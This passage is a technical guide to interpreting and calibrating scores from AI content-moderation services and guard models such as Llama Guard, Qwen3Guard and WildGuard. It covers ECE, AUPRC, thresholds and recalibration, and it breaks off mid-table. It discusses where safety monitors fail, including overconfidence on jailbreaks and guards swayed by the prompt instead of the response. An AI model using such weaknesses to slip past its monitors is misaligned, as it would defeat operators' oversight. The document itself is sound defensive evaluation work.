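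Developers can't check the promise of consistency until OpenAI releases a successor to the model, and in June 2026 it was still documenting the September 2024 version. OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated name for this model and a name ending in "latest". Developers whose rules are tuned to particular scores are safer requesting the dated version, so that an upgrade doesn't change the scores without warning.

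OpenAI's June document, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category but gives no figures that support the claim of calibration. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like AUC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are calibrated.

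AUPRC also depends on how common violations are in the test set. A classifier that ranked items at random would have an AUPRC about equal to the share of items that are violations, so 0.637 is impressive if that share is 5% and poor if it is 60%. The document doesn't give the share. Its evaluations date from September 2024, and those in the table of categories use only public data.

Results also depend on the test set's policy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of OpenAI's service and measured an AUPRC of 0.856 on OpenAI's own test set but 0.588 on ToxicChat. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, a category the service didn't have, the AUPRC was 0.035. A low score from a moderation service may therefore mean only that its training didn't cover the harm in question, and a buyer should compare the category definitions with their own policy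 before comparing any numbers.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would give the probability that content fits OpenAI's category, not that it breaks the customer's rules. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI defines that category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so the high score is correct, but a film site would have no reason to remove the picture. OpenAI also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

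A score of 0 can mean that the service didn't assess the category. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, and the service returns 0 for each of them when a developer sends an image without text. An image that shows harassment would then get a harassment score of 0. A separate field lists the input types that each score covers, and developers should use it to record these zeros as missing before they average or add up scores. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores, so the application needs a rule for that case.

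#### Why the flagging cut-off stays hidden

The response contains the flags and scores but not the thresholds that connect them. If the service uses a fixed threshold for violence and flags an image that scores 0.35, as in the forum example, the threshold is at most 0.35. If it does not flag another image that scores 0.30, the threshold is above 0.30. A single response gives only one such bound per category, which is not enough to determine the threshold.

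A developer could narrow the range of possible cut-offs by collecting many responses. This works only if each category has one fixed cut-off on the reported score, which OpenAI doesn't document, and only until the model changes. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer suggested that OpenAI return the threshold with each response.

A cut-off score is of limited use without figures for how many violations it catches and how much harmless content it flags. For ORES, a service that scored Wikipedia edits, Wikimedia published a cut-off of 0.148 for the model of damaging edits on English Wikipedia, with a recall of 0.908 and a filter rate of 0.743. Reviewers who read only the edits above that score could expect to skip about three-quarters of all edits and still see 91% of the damaging ones.

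OpenAI's customers have to produce such figures themselves by labelling a sample of their own traffic. Without labels, they can use the flags as a first pass and the scores to order a review queue within one category. They need labels before treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance or ranking a harassment score against a self-harm score.

### Google's likelihood and severity bands

Google filters Gemini's output in two products that return very different amounts of information. In the Gemini API, developers can set the filter to block content whose probability of being unsafe is at least low, at least medium, or high. If the filter blocks something, the request fails and the API returns an error code instead of the content. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

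This output is a verdict with three possible strictness settings. A developer can run a benign sample through each setting and pick the strictest one with a tolerable block rate. They can't build a review queue from the verdicts, because the API error contains no score, and they can't check whether a blocked response was harmful, because they never receive it.

The enterprise version on Google Cloud, formerly part of Vertex AI, returns a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm and assigns each score to a band. Google Cloud's filter documentation doesn't give the boundaries of the bands, but in its sample outputs a probability score of 0.23 for sexually explicit content is rated NEGLIGIBLE and one of 0.72 for harassment is rated MEDIUM. If 0.23 were a calibrated probability, almost a quarter of responses with that score would be sexually explicit. Either the score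 isn't calibrated or the band's name is misleading, so developers need to test both before relying on them.

The settings also need care:

- With the default setting for recent models, OFF, the service returns no ratings at all. BLOCK_NONE returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it.
- Google Cloud's filter documentation gives a method called SEVERITY, which uses both scores, as the default for recent models. An older reference page, Google's *SafetySetting*, gives the default as the probability score alone. The safest course is to set the method explicitly.
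- The settings in the web console use only the probability score, so a threshold tested there may block different responses when a developer sets its counterpart through the API.
- The documentation describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, yet the samples show up to eight digits or more. A developer who plans a threshold at 0.97 should check which of these the live service returns.

BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH is the most lenient blocking threshold. According to the documentation, it blocks a response when either the probability score or the severity score is HIGH. Read literally, even this setting blocks a response that is very unlikely to be harmful if the harm would be severe. A rule based on probability multiplied by harm might allow the same response. An operator who wants to weigh expected harm can use the two separate scores, but has to decide how much worse a severity of 0.8 is than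 one of 0.4, because Google defines no ratio between them.

Google guarantees that it won't update the configurable filter for a Gemini version it has already released, so an operator who tests a threshold on one version should get the same filter until they switch to another. Changes in traffic can still make the threshold wrong.

### Microsoft's severity levels

Azure AI Content Safety returns a category and a whole number for severity, but no likelihood. (Microsoft's product page, *Foundry Safety*, uses a newer name for the service.) According to Microsoft's API reference, *Content Safety Service*, text analysis uses four severity levels by default, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6, but a developer can request all eight levels from 0 to 7. It makes sense to request all eight, because levels the service has merged, such as 4 and 5, can't be separated later. For images without text, only the four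 levels are available.

A severity level doesn't show how sure the classifier is. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* illustrates a false positive with the sentence "you are a good person", which the system flags as hate at level 4. That level is meant for insulting or demeaning language, or other harm of medium intensity, and nothing in the output distinguishes this mistaken 4 from a correct one.

Computing average precision requires only a ranking, and Azure's eight levels provide a coarse one with seven possible cut-offs. Inan and colleagues were therefore too strict in leaving Azure out of their main comparison because it returned no probability score, which they considered necessary for the metric. The levels do limit the choice of threshold. If level 4 and above flags 0.3% of benign traffic and level 5 and above flags 0.04%, an operator with a limit of 0.1% has to use level 5, however much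 that reduces recall.

Converting the levels to decimals doesn't add any information. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a software wrapper, *Azure Content Safety*, describes a "score" equal to the severity divided by 7. A level of 4 becomes 0.57, and a developer who sees only the wrapper's output could easily mistake that for a 57% chance of a violation.

Microsoft's guardrails for models on its Foundry platform label severity as safe, low, medium or high. In the documentation, Microsoft describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive. But it also says that "low" flags everything of low severity and above, while "high" flags only the most severe content, which implies the reverse. An operator who wanted the strictest filter and relied on the first description could choose the least strict one.

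The levels can be used directly for standard responses, such as hiding everything at level 6, and for sending the worst content to specialists. Getting a probability requires labeling items at each level and measuring what fraction are violations. Microsoft gives no general estimate of accuracy in its note and suggests starting an evaluation with, for example, 50 items per category. That is enough to expose a badly wrong setting, but even if the service flags none of 50 benign items, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

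### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help publishers moderate comments. Its scores have an unusually clear definition. A toxicity score of 0.8 means about 8 in 10 readers would perceive the comment as toxic, so the score predicts readers' opinions rather than measuring how toxic the comment is.

Perspective's scores are clearly defined, but they have changed over time. The public dataset *RealToxicityPrompts* contains texts that its creators scored with Perspective in 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored them in February 2023 and found that the average toxicity score had fallen by 34%, with the largest change among texts that had scored above 0.75. Unless readers had become far more tolerant in three years, at least one of the two sets of scores was badly calibrated.

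Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help directly with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Operators who want to keep their old flag rates with a new classifier need recent traffic scored by both, so they must collect Perspective's scores before it closes. They should also store the texts and the scoring date, because the scores alone will be hard to interpret once nobody can reproduce them.

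### How guard models turn words into scores

Most open-weight guard models are language models that give their safety verdicts as text. Meta's Llama Guard is typical. The operator gives it a list of prohibited categories and a conversation, and it writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line.

A language model chooses each word by assigning a probability to every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard so that "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, which allows the operator to read a score from the probabilities of the first token. To leave out the probability of other tokens, developers commonly calculate

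score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Applying the sigmoid function to the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit gives the same number.

The score can depend on spelling, because a model may divide its probability for one answer among tokens such as "Yes", "yes" and " yes". *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models, adds up the variants of each answer among the most likely tokens. Suppose the model gives "Yes" (unsafe) a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.05. Comparing only the capitalised words gives a score of 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. Adding the variants gives 0.55/0.90, or 0.61. The difference could matter near a threshold, so two teams that run the same model should agree on the formula before they share a threshold.

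Operators who read only the written answer lose the score. A model that writes the more likely label in effect applies a threshold of 0.5, regardless of the operator's traffic or the consequences of errors. Extracting the score requires token probabilities, which some hosting services don't expose. It is better to store the difference between the logits than a rounded score. Differences of 7 and 10 correspond to scores of 0.9991 and 0.99995, which both round to 1.00, and on a service where violations are rare the right threshold may lie between them.

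The resulting score can rank exchanges as is, but it can't yet be read as a probability of violation. One reason is that 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's training set were unsafe. Even if its scores were calibrated on similar data, they would be much too high for ordinary traffic, where far fewer prompts are unsafe.

The score also depends on the instructions. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt and 0.872 with a few examples added. The model was the same each time, so a threshold applies only to the model and prompt it was set for. An operator who edits a policy definition should retest the threshold.

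Llama Guard's standard output has one score for the whole list of categories. The operator can get a separate score for weapons by running the model again with weapons as the only category. Each category scored this way requires one extra run.

#### Three-way labels

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these severity levels, but defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications' policies differ on it. This is closer to uncertainty than to severity. An ambiguous question about a pathogen could be labeled controversial, while a petty insult that every policy prohibits would be labeled unsafe.

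The way the Qwen team created the "controversial" label supports this reading. The team divided the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, however serious they are.

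As delivered, the label lets an operator choose between two policies. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The better choice varies widely between test sets, as the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts show. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.)

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
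| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The report's headline average for this model is 90.0, but that figure uses whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the answers. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best competing model in the comparison. The third label is still useful to an operator who knows which policy they want, and operators can use it to send disputed cases to reviewers.

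The standard version of Qwen3Guard returns its verdict as text. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of Arabic safety evaluation, used pattern matching to extract the safety label, the category of harm and, for responses, whether the response was a refusal. To get a finer score, an operator can read the probabilities of the three labels as the model begins to write one. If they are 0.30 for unsafe, 0.45 for controversial and 0.25 for safe, the score is 0.30 under the loose policy, which counts only "unsafe", and 0.75 under the strict policy, which also counts "controversial". The two-label formula, which divides the probability of "unsafe" by the sum for "unsafe" and "safe", would give 0.55, which matches neither policy.

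A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, labels the text after every token, so an operator can stop a harmful response while the main model is still writing it. OpenAI's moderation scores are available only once the whole response is. But in a 500-token response, the streaming classifier has 500 chances to raise a false alarm. If the operator stops a response at the first "unsafe" label, the false-positive rate per response can be much higher than the rate per token, so the operator needs to measure the per-response rate on complete responses.

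## Testing whether scores rank well and are calibrated

An operator can test ranking and calibration on the same labelled exchanges, as long as nobody used them to train the classifier or choose its threshold. The two properties need separate measures, because a classifier can have either one without the other.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, the operator sorts the exchanges into bins by score and plots the share of each bin's exchanges that are violations against the bin's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the share equals the average score. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

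The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (over bins b) (n_b / N) × |share of violations in b − average score in b|

Here n_b is the number of exchanges in bin b, and N is the total number of exchanges. The table gives a worked example with 1,000 exchanges.

| Score range | Exchanges | Average score | Violations | Share of violations | Gap | Gap × n_b / N |
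|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.083. In the top bin, where an operator might put a threshold, the scores are off by 0.20, but the many low-scoring exchanges lower the average. On live traffic almost every exchange is in the lowest bin, which is why the example service's ECE looked excellent even though its scores on flagged exchanges were far too high.

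A random sample doesn't help much with this problem, because 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from the service would probably include at most one flagged exchange. If the operator labels 1,000 flagged exchanges instead, about 18 will be violations. That puts the true rate between about 1.1% and 2.8%, which is precise enough to show that a score of 0.97 is far too high.

ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose the lowest bin in the table consists of 300 exchanges with an average score of 0.01 and 300 with an average of 0.09. Each group contains six violations, a true rate of 2%, so the first group's scores are too low and the second group's are too high. Giving each group its own bin raises the ECE from 0.083 to 0.089 without changing any score. One check is to recalculate ECE with bins that each hold the same number of items. When Hu did this, the models stayed in the same order.

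Small test sets make classifiers look worse calibrated than they are. In a bin of 50 exchanges with a true rate of 50%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 6 percentage points on average through chance alone. ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, so these chance errors don't cancel out.

Many studies of guard models use a version of ECE that compares the classifier's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. A score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe". Suppose 100 exchanges score 0.95 and 90 of them are violations, while another 100 score 0.05 and none are. The classifier is 95% confident throughout and 190 of its 200 verdicts are right, so this version gives an ECE of zero, even though the scores in both groups are 0.05 too high. An operator who wants to set a threshold on the score should compare scores with the actual rate of violations.

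### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss don't need bins. With y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 for a benign exchange, and p the score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both. Each is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a classifier gets the best expected score by returning the true probability. If a classifier returns p for an exchange whose true probability is q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

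Log loss is far more sensitive to confident mistakes than squared error is. A benign exchange with a score of 0.97 adds 0.94 to the sum of squared errors, and raising its score to 0.9999 adds only another 0.06. The same change raises the exchange's log loss from 3.5 to 9.2.

Both measures mix calibration with the ability to tell violations from benign exchanges, so a poor result doesn't show which one is at fault. They can also favour a useless classifier when violations are rare. On the example service, a classifier that gave every exchange a score of 0 would have a Brier score of 0.00001. The actual classifier gives about 5,000 benign exchanges a day a score near 0.97, so its Brier score is about 0.0005, nearly 50 times worse, although it catches 90% of violations. (Log loss would be infinite for the classifier that always returns 0, because it gives real violations no chance at all.)

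### Measuring the ranking

AUROC is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random benign exchange. It equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a classifier could have an AUROC of 0.999 and catch no violations when its false-positive rate is limited to 0.1%.

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which makes it more informative when violations are rare. But it changes with the share of violations in the test set, and it averages over thresholds the operator would never use.

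The direct test is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 0.1% of the benign test exchanges, then calculates the share of violations it flags. This doesn't measure calibration or performance at other thresholds, and it requires many benign exchanges. Hu's benchmark has about 700 benign items, so a 0.1% limit would not allow even one false positive.

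The choice of measure can change which classifier looks better. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. Reasoning raised accuracy and generally raised AUROC. But with false positives limited to 1%, a safety classifier fine-tuned for the study caught 40.0% of unsafe content without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe content but also flagged 15.3% of safe content.

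### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve tests whether a classifier's confidence identifies its mistakes, which matters if people are to review the doubtful cases. The operator sorts the verdicts from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the first k of N:

coverage = k / N

selective risk = errors among the first k verdicts / k

*CorrectGuard* (2026) applies these formulas to guardrail verdicts, using a separate estimate of the chance that each verdict is correct. Averaging the selective risk over every k from 1 to N gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. If two of ten verdicts are wrong, the AURC is 0.03 when the wrong verdicts are the two least confident and 0.49 when they are the two most confident.

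AURC also rises with the total number of errors, so a less accurate model can have a worse AURC even if it is just as good at identifying its mistakes. AURC weights false alarms and misses equally, so on the example service, a classifier that allowed everything would have an AURC close to zero because it would be wrong only once in 100,000 exchanges.

### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration errors (ECE) were still high, at 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge). On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration also varied greatly between benchmarks, with Llama Guard's ECE at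 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On a set of these, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right. If both figures are for the same verdicts, overconfidence can therefore account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest, which is most of the error, must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, but a reliability diagram would show it.

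A guard's calibration also depends on which model wrote the responses it judges. For the same set of jailbreaks, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala. Each group was only part of the test set, so some of the difference is probably due to chance. Still, an operator who replaces the main model should test the guard again.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Most guards predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and how probable it would be if it were unsafe, then compares the two. The table shows averages for six of the guards.

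| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked content best of the 13 guards but had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, which ranked content much worse. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, which suggests that it made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Lek and colleagues also measured such mistakes directly, as the share of items that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's share was substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's.

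The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard, because Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. Its ECE was 0.269 on OpenAI's moderation set, where loose mode gives much better verdicts, but only 0.032 on a set of responses from XSTest. Some of the apparent miscalibration may therefore come from a mismatch between the guard's policy and the test labels.

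ECE figures from different studies aren't comparable. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation set, Liu and colleagues report 33.8%, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, the figures are 14.5% and 7.7%. Differences in prompts, bins or data handling could contribute to these gaps. A buyer choosing between guards should run them through the same test.

### Good ranking with poor calibration, and the reverse

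Messoudi and Mansar measured ranking and calibration for a range of models and found every combination of good and bad. Three examples in the table come from a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. The fourth comes from judging whether Stack Overflow posts are relevant to a query.

| Model and task | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Kev after fine-tuning, prompt injection | 0.995 | 0.024 |
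| Qwen3Guard, prompt injection | 0.968 | 0.474 |
| Kev as released, Stack Overflow relevance | 0.599 | 0.051 |
| Span-01, prompt injection | 0.288 | 0.441 |

Half of the prompt-injection items were attacks, so Qwen3Guard's ECE of 0.474 is consistent with almost all its scores being near the same end of the scale. A threshold of 0.5 would then be wrong about nearly half the items, but a threshold chosen on labelled data could still separate attacks from harmless prompts very well. Recalibration could fix these scores, but it couldn't help the released version of Kev on Stack Overflow, whose scores were already close to calibrated and ranked items little better than chance. Span-01 ranked attacks below harmless prompts more often than not, so reversing its scores would have improved its ranking.

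One confidence measure can be better calibrated than another from the same model but rank cases worse. Hu measured the confidence of six general-purpose language models in two ways, using the probability of the verdict token and a rating from 1 to 10 that the model wrote out. For all six, the written rating was better calibrated but worse at identifying errors. Switching OLMo-2-7B from token probabilities to ratings cut its ECE from 0.127 to 0.040 but raised its AURC from 0.246 to 0.305. A developer who compared only ECE would choose the ratings and send reviewers a worse selection of cases.

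### What accuracy and calibration hide about errors

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, tests these six models and four dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones.

The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but some missed more harmful items. WildGuard flagged 13.1% of benign items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The training data for WildGuard and another guard, Aegis, overlapped with the benchmarks, which may have improved their results.

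Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These figures show the direction of a model's errors but don't measure calibration. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 exchanges a score of 0.8 and flags them all, it is right about all 80 violations and wrong about all 20 benign exchanges, so its accuracy doesn't match its 80% confidence in either group.

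Hu sharply reduced each general-purpose model's ECE using a constant called the temperature. Hu fitted it on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one benchmark and applied them to others, which helped much less. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

#### Human review of the least confident verdicts

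Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of a model's confidence scores, so it can't improve the choice of cases for human review. To test that choice, Hu removed each model's least confident verdicts, as if sending them to human reviewers, and measured the error rate among the rest. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, gives the share of each model's errors that were in the least confident half of its verdicts. Choosing half the cases at random would give about 50%.

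| Model | Error rate with no review | Error rate after removing 20% | Error rate after removing 50% | Errors in the removed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

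Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had almost identical expected calibration errors (0.126 and 0.127), but Qwen2.5-32B would be far more useful to reviewers. OLMo-2-7B would still be wrong in about a quarter of the cases it decided alone.

A service with 10 million exchanges a day could not have people review half of them. The 20% column is closer to practice, but 20% is still far too many to review. The error rates also come from test sets in which half of the items are harmful, so they show which model's confidence is more useful, but not how many errors would remain on live traffic.

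#### The best model depends on prevalence and cost

To compare the models' overall losses, Hu used the formula

loss = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal costs, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest loss up to a prevalence of 10%, and Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest at 25% and 50%. When a miss cost ten times as much, OLMo-2-7B led only at 1% and Qwen2.5-32B from 5% to 25%, while Gemma-2-9B led at 50%.

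These comparisons use each model's default verdict. Llama-3.1-8B would raise fewer false alarms with a higher threshold, and OLMo-2-7B would have fewer misses with a lower one. An operator with access to the scores should choose a threshold for each model before comparing the losses.

### Testing what the score responds to

A classifier can do well on all these measures for the wrong reasons. Paired tests can reveal this by changing one thing that shouldn't matter. Hu had models answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it unflagged, then swapped the letters. On a benchmark of moral judgments, the swap raised OLMo-2-7B's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73% and cut its miss rate from 80% to 2%. Any threshold or calibration fitted with the first prompt would not work with the second.

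Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with both safe and unsafe prompts, and asked each guard to judge only the response. The share that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe was 42 percentage points higher after unsafe prompts. The difference was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and zero for ShieldGemma, which uses a separate template for judging responses. Liu and colleagues found that the prompt also affects how Llama Guard 3 judges responses. When they replaced the response with a single space, the model's average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

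Ordinary test sets may not reveal that a guard is reacting to the prompt rather than the response, because unsafe responses usually follow unsafe prompts. But if the main model refuses most harmful requests, such a guard will flag many of those refusals.

### Saturated scores

A score is saturated when nearly all its values are at the ends of the scale. Suppose 3% of benign exchanges score exactly 1. An operator with a 1% limit on false positives then has no usable threshold, because flagging the exchanges that score 1 exceeds the limit and any stricter rule flags nothing. The operator also can't use the scores to rank the flagged exchanges for reviewers. The scores are no use as probabilities, because a score of 1 doesn't mean a violation is certain.

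This is why the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1, lost most of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and setting aside the least confident half of its verdicts cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The reasoning guard's verdicts also seemed to depend little on its reasoning, since regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

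That study tested only one reasoning guard, but Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern across several families of models. They stopped models partway through their reasoning and read off the probability of "unsafe" at each point. For one safe prompt, the probability rose from 9% to 99% by the end. Averaged over false positives, it rose steadily during reasoning, so mistakes ended up with scores as extreme as those of correct verdicts. But reasoning helped the model QwQ-32B detect unsupported answers on a set of questions about Covid. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning, compared with 26.6% when it answered directly.

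#### Rounding and coarse scores

Rounding can make scores look saturated. Storing the difference between the logits, also called the log-odds, avoids this. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, recorded the log-odds alongside each probability. Log-odds are still limited if the model's server returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens. In that study, between 84% and 99% of the Gemma model's scores were at this limit. An operator should check for both problems before giving up on a classifier.

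Recalibration can correct overconfidence, but it can't fix scores that no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on scientific questions, makes this distinction and advises checking the ranking before using scores to route cases.

Confidence ratings that a model writes out are often too coarse for a strict threshold. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one model's ratings of its own answers took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for ratings from 0 to 100, and the ratings ranked examples much as its token probabilities did. But when the model answered without reasoning, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 10.0% with the ratings and 30.6% with the token probabilities, and recall with the ratings was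 zero on five of the nine test sets.

Averaging several scores can restore some of the missing detail. *ConformalGuard* (2026) used GPT-4o to score emails for phishing and compared a single score with the mean of three. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, and recall from 28.5% to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores QwQ-32B gave with and without reasoning. Recall on the Covid questions rose to 79.2%, higher than with either score alone. Both methods require running the model more than once per item, so they suit a later stage of a cascade better than the first stage, which screens everything.

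## Converting scores into probabilities

To convert scores into probabilities, an operator labels a sample of traffic and fits a function that maps each score to the share of items with that score that are violations. The classifier doesn't change. Fitting the function takes minutes, but getting suitable labels can take weeks.

### Defining the event

A probability can be checked only if it refers to a specific event, such as "a trained reviewer applying version 12 of the policy would call this exchange a violation." This wording fixes the unit, the judge and the rules, whereas "this exchange is harmful" is too vague to check.

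The policy version matters because editing the policy changes the event, and also changes the scores if the classifier reads the policy. Rafe and Das found that their question about aggressive driving was picking up police pursuits, so they excluded them. Jev's average probability then fell from 0.395 to 0.160 on the 13 accounts in a test sample that mentioned a pursuit. They also gave their human coders the same criteria as the model, hid the model's answers from them, and told them to label what each account stated rather than what had probably happened. A safety team has to tell its reviewers whether to judge what a user asked for or what the user probably intended.

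Disagreement among reviewers also affects the probability. If 60% of trained reviewers would call an exchange a violation, the majority of three randomly chosen reviewers will do so 64.8% of the time. If only 20% would, the majority will do so 10.4% of the time. Majority labels therefore push probabilities towards 0 and 1. If a single reviewer makes the final decision, the operator should keep each reviewer's vote as a separate label.

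Dropping disputed cases, as Rafe and Das did, can make a classifier look better than it is. Jev's F1 score was 0.908 without the 49 disputed cases, but counting them all as errors would lower it to 0.875. Disputes made up 2% of their cases, and a contested safety policy could easily produce a larger share.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most where violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of benign exchanges as violations, a score band with a true violation rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of about 1.1%. A second reviewer should therefore check every low-scoring exchange labeled a violation.

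Past bans and user reports are cheaper than new labels, but they omit violations that nobody noticed. Rafe and Das found a similar problem when they compared Jev with the tick-box fields on official crash forms. For drug involvement, Jev's agreement was 0.48 with the forms and 0.96 with human readers of the same accounts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forms often left out what the officer had written in the account.

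### Sampling live traffic

A random sample contains too few violations, so the operator should label a larger share of high-scoring exchanges and record the sampling rate for each score band. The table shows one day at the example service, assuming the 500 highest-scoring flags include 50 of the 90 violations it catches.

| Score band | Exchanges | Labelled | Violations found | Weight per label | Estimated violations |
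|---|---|---|---|---|---|
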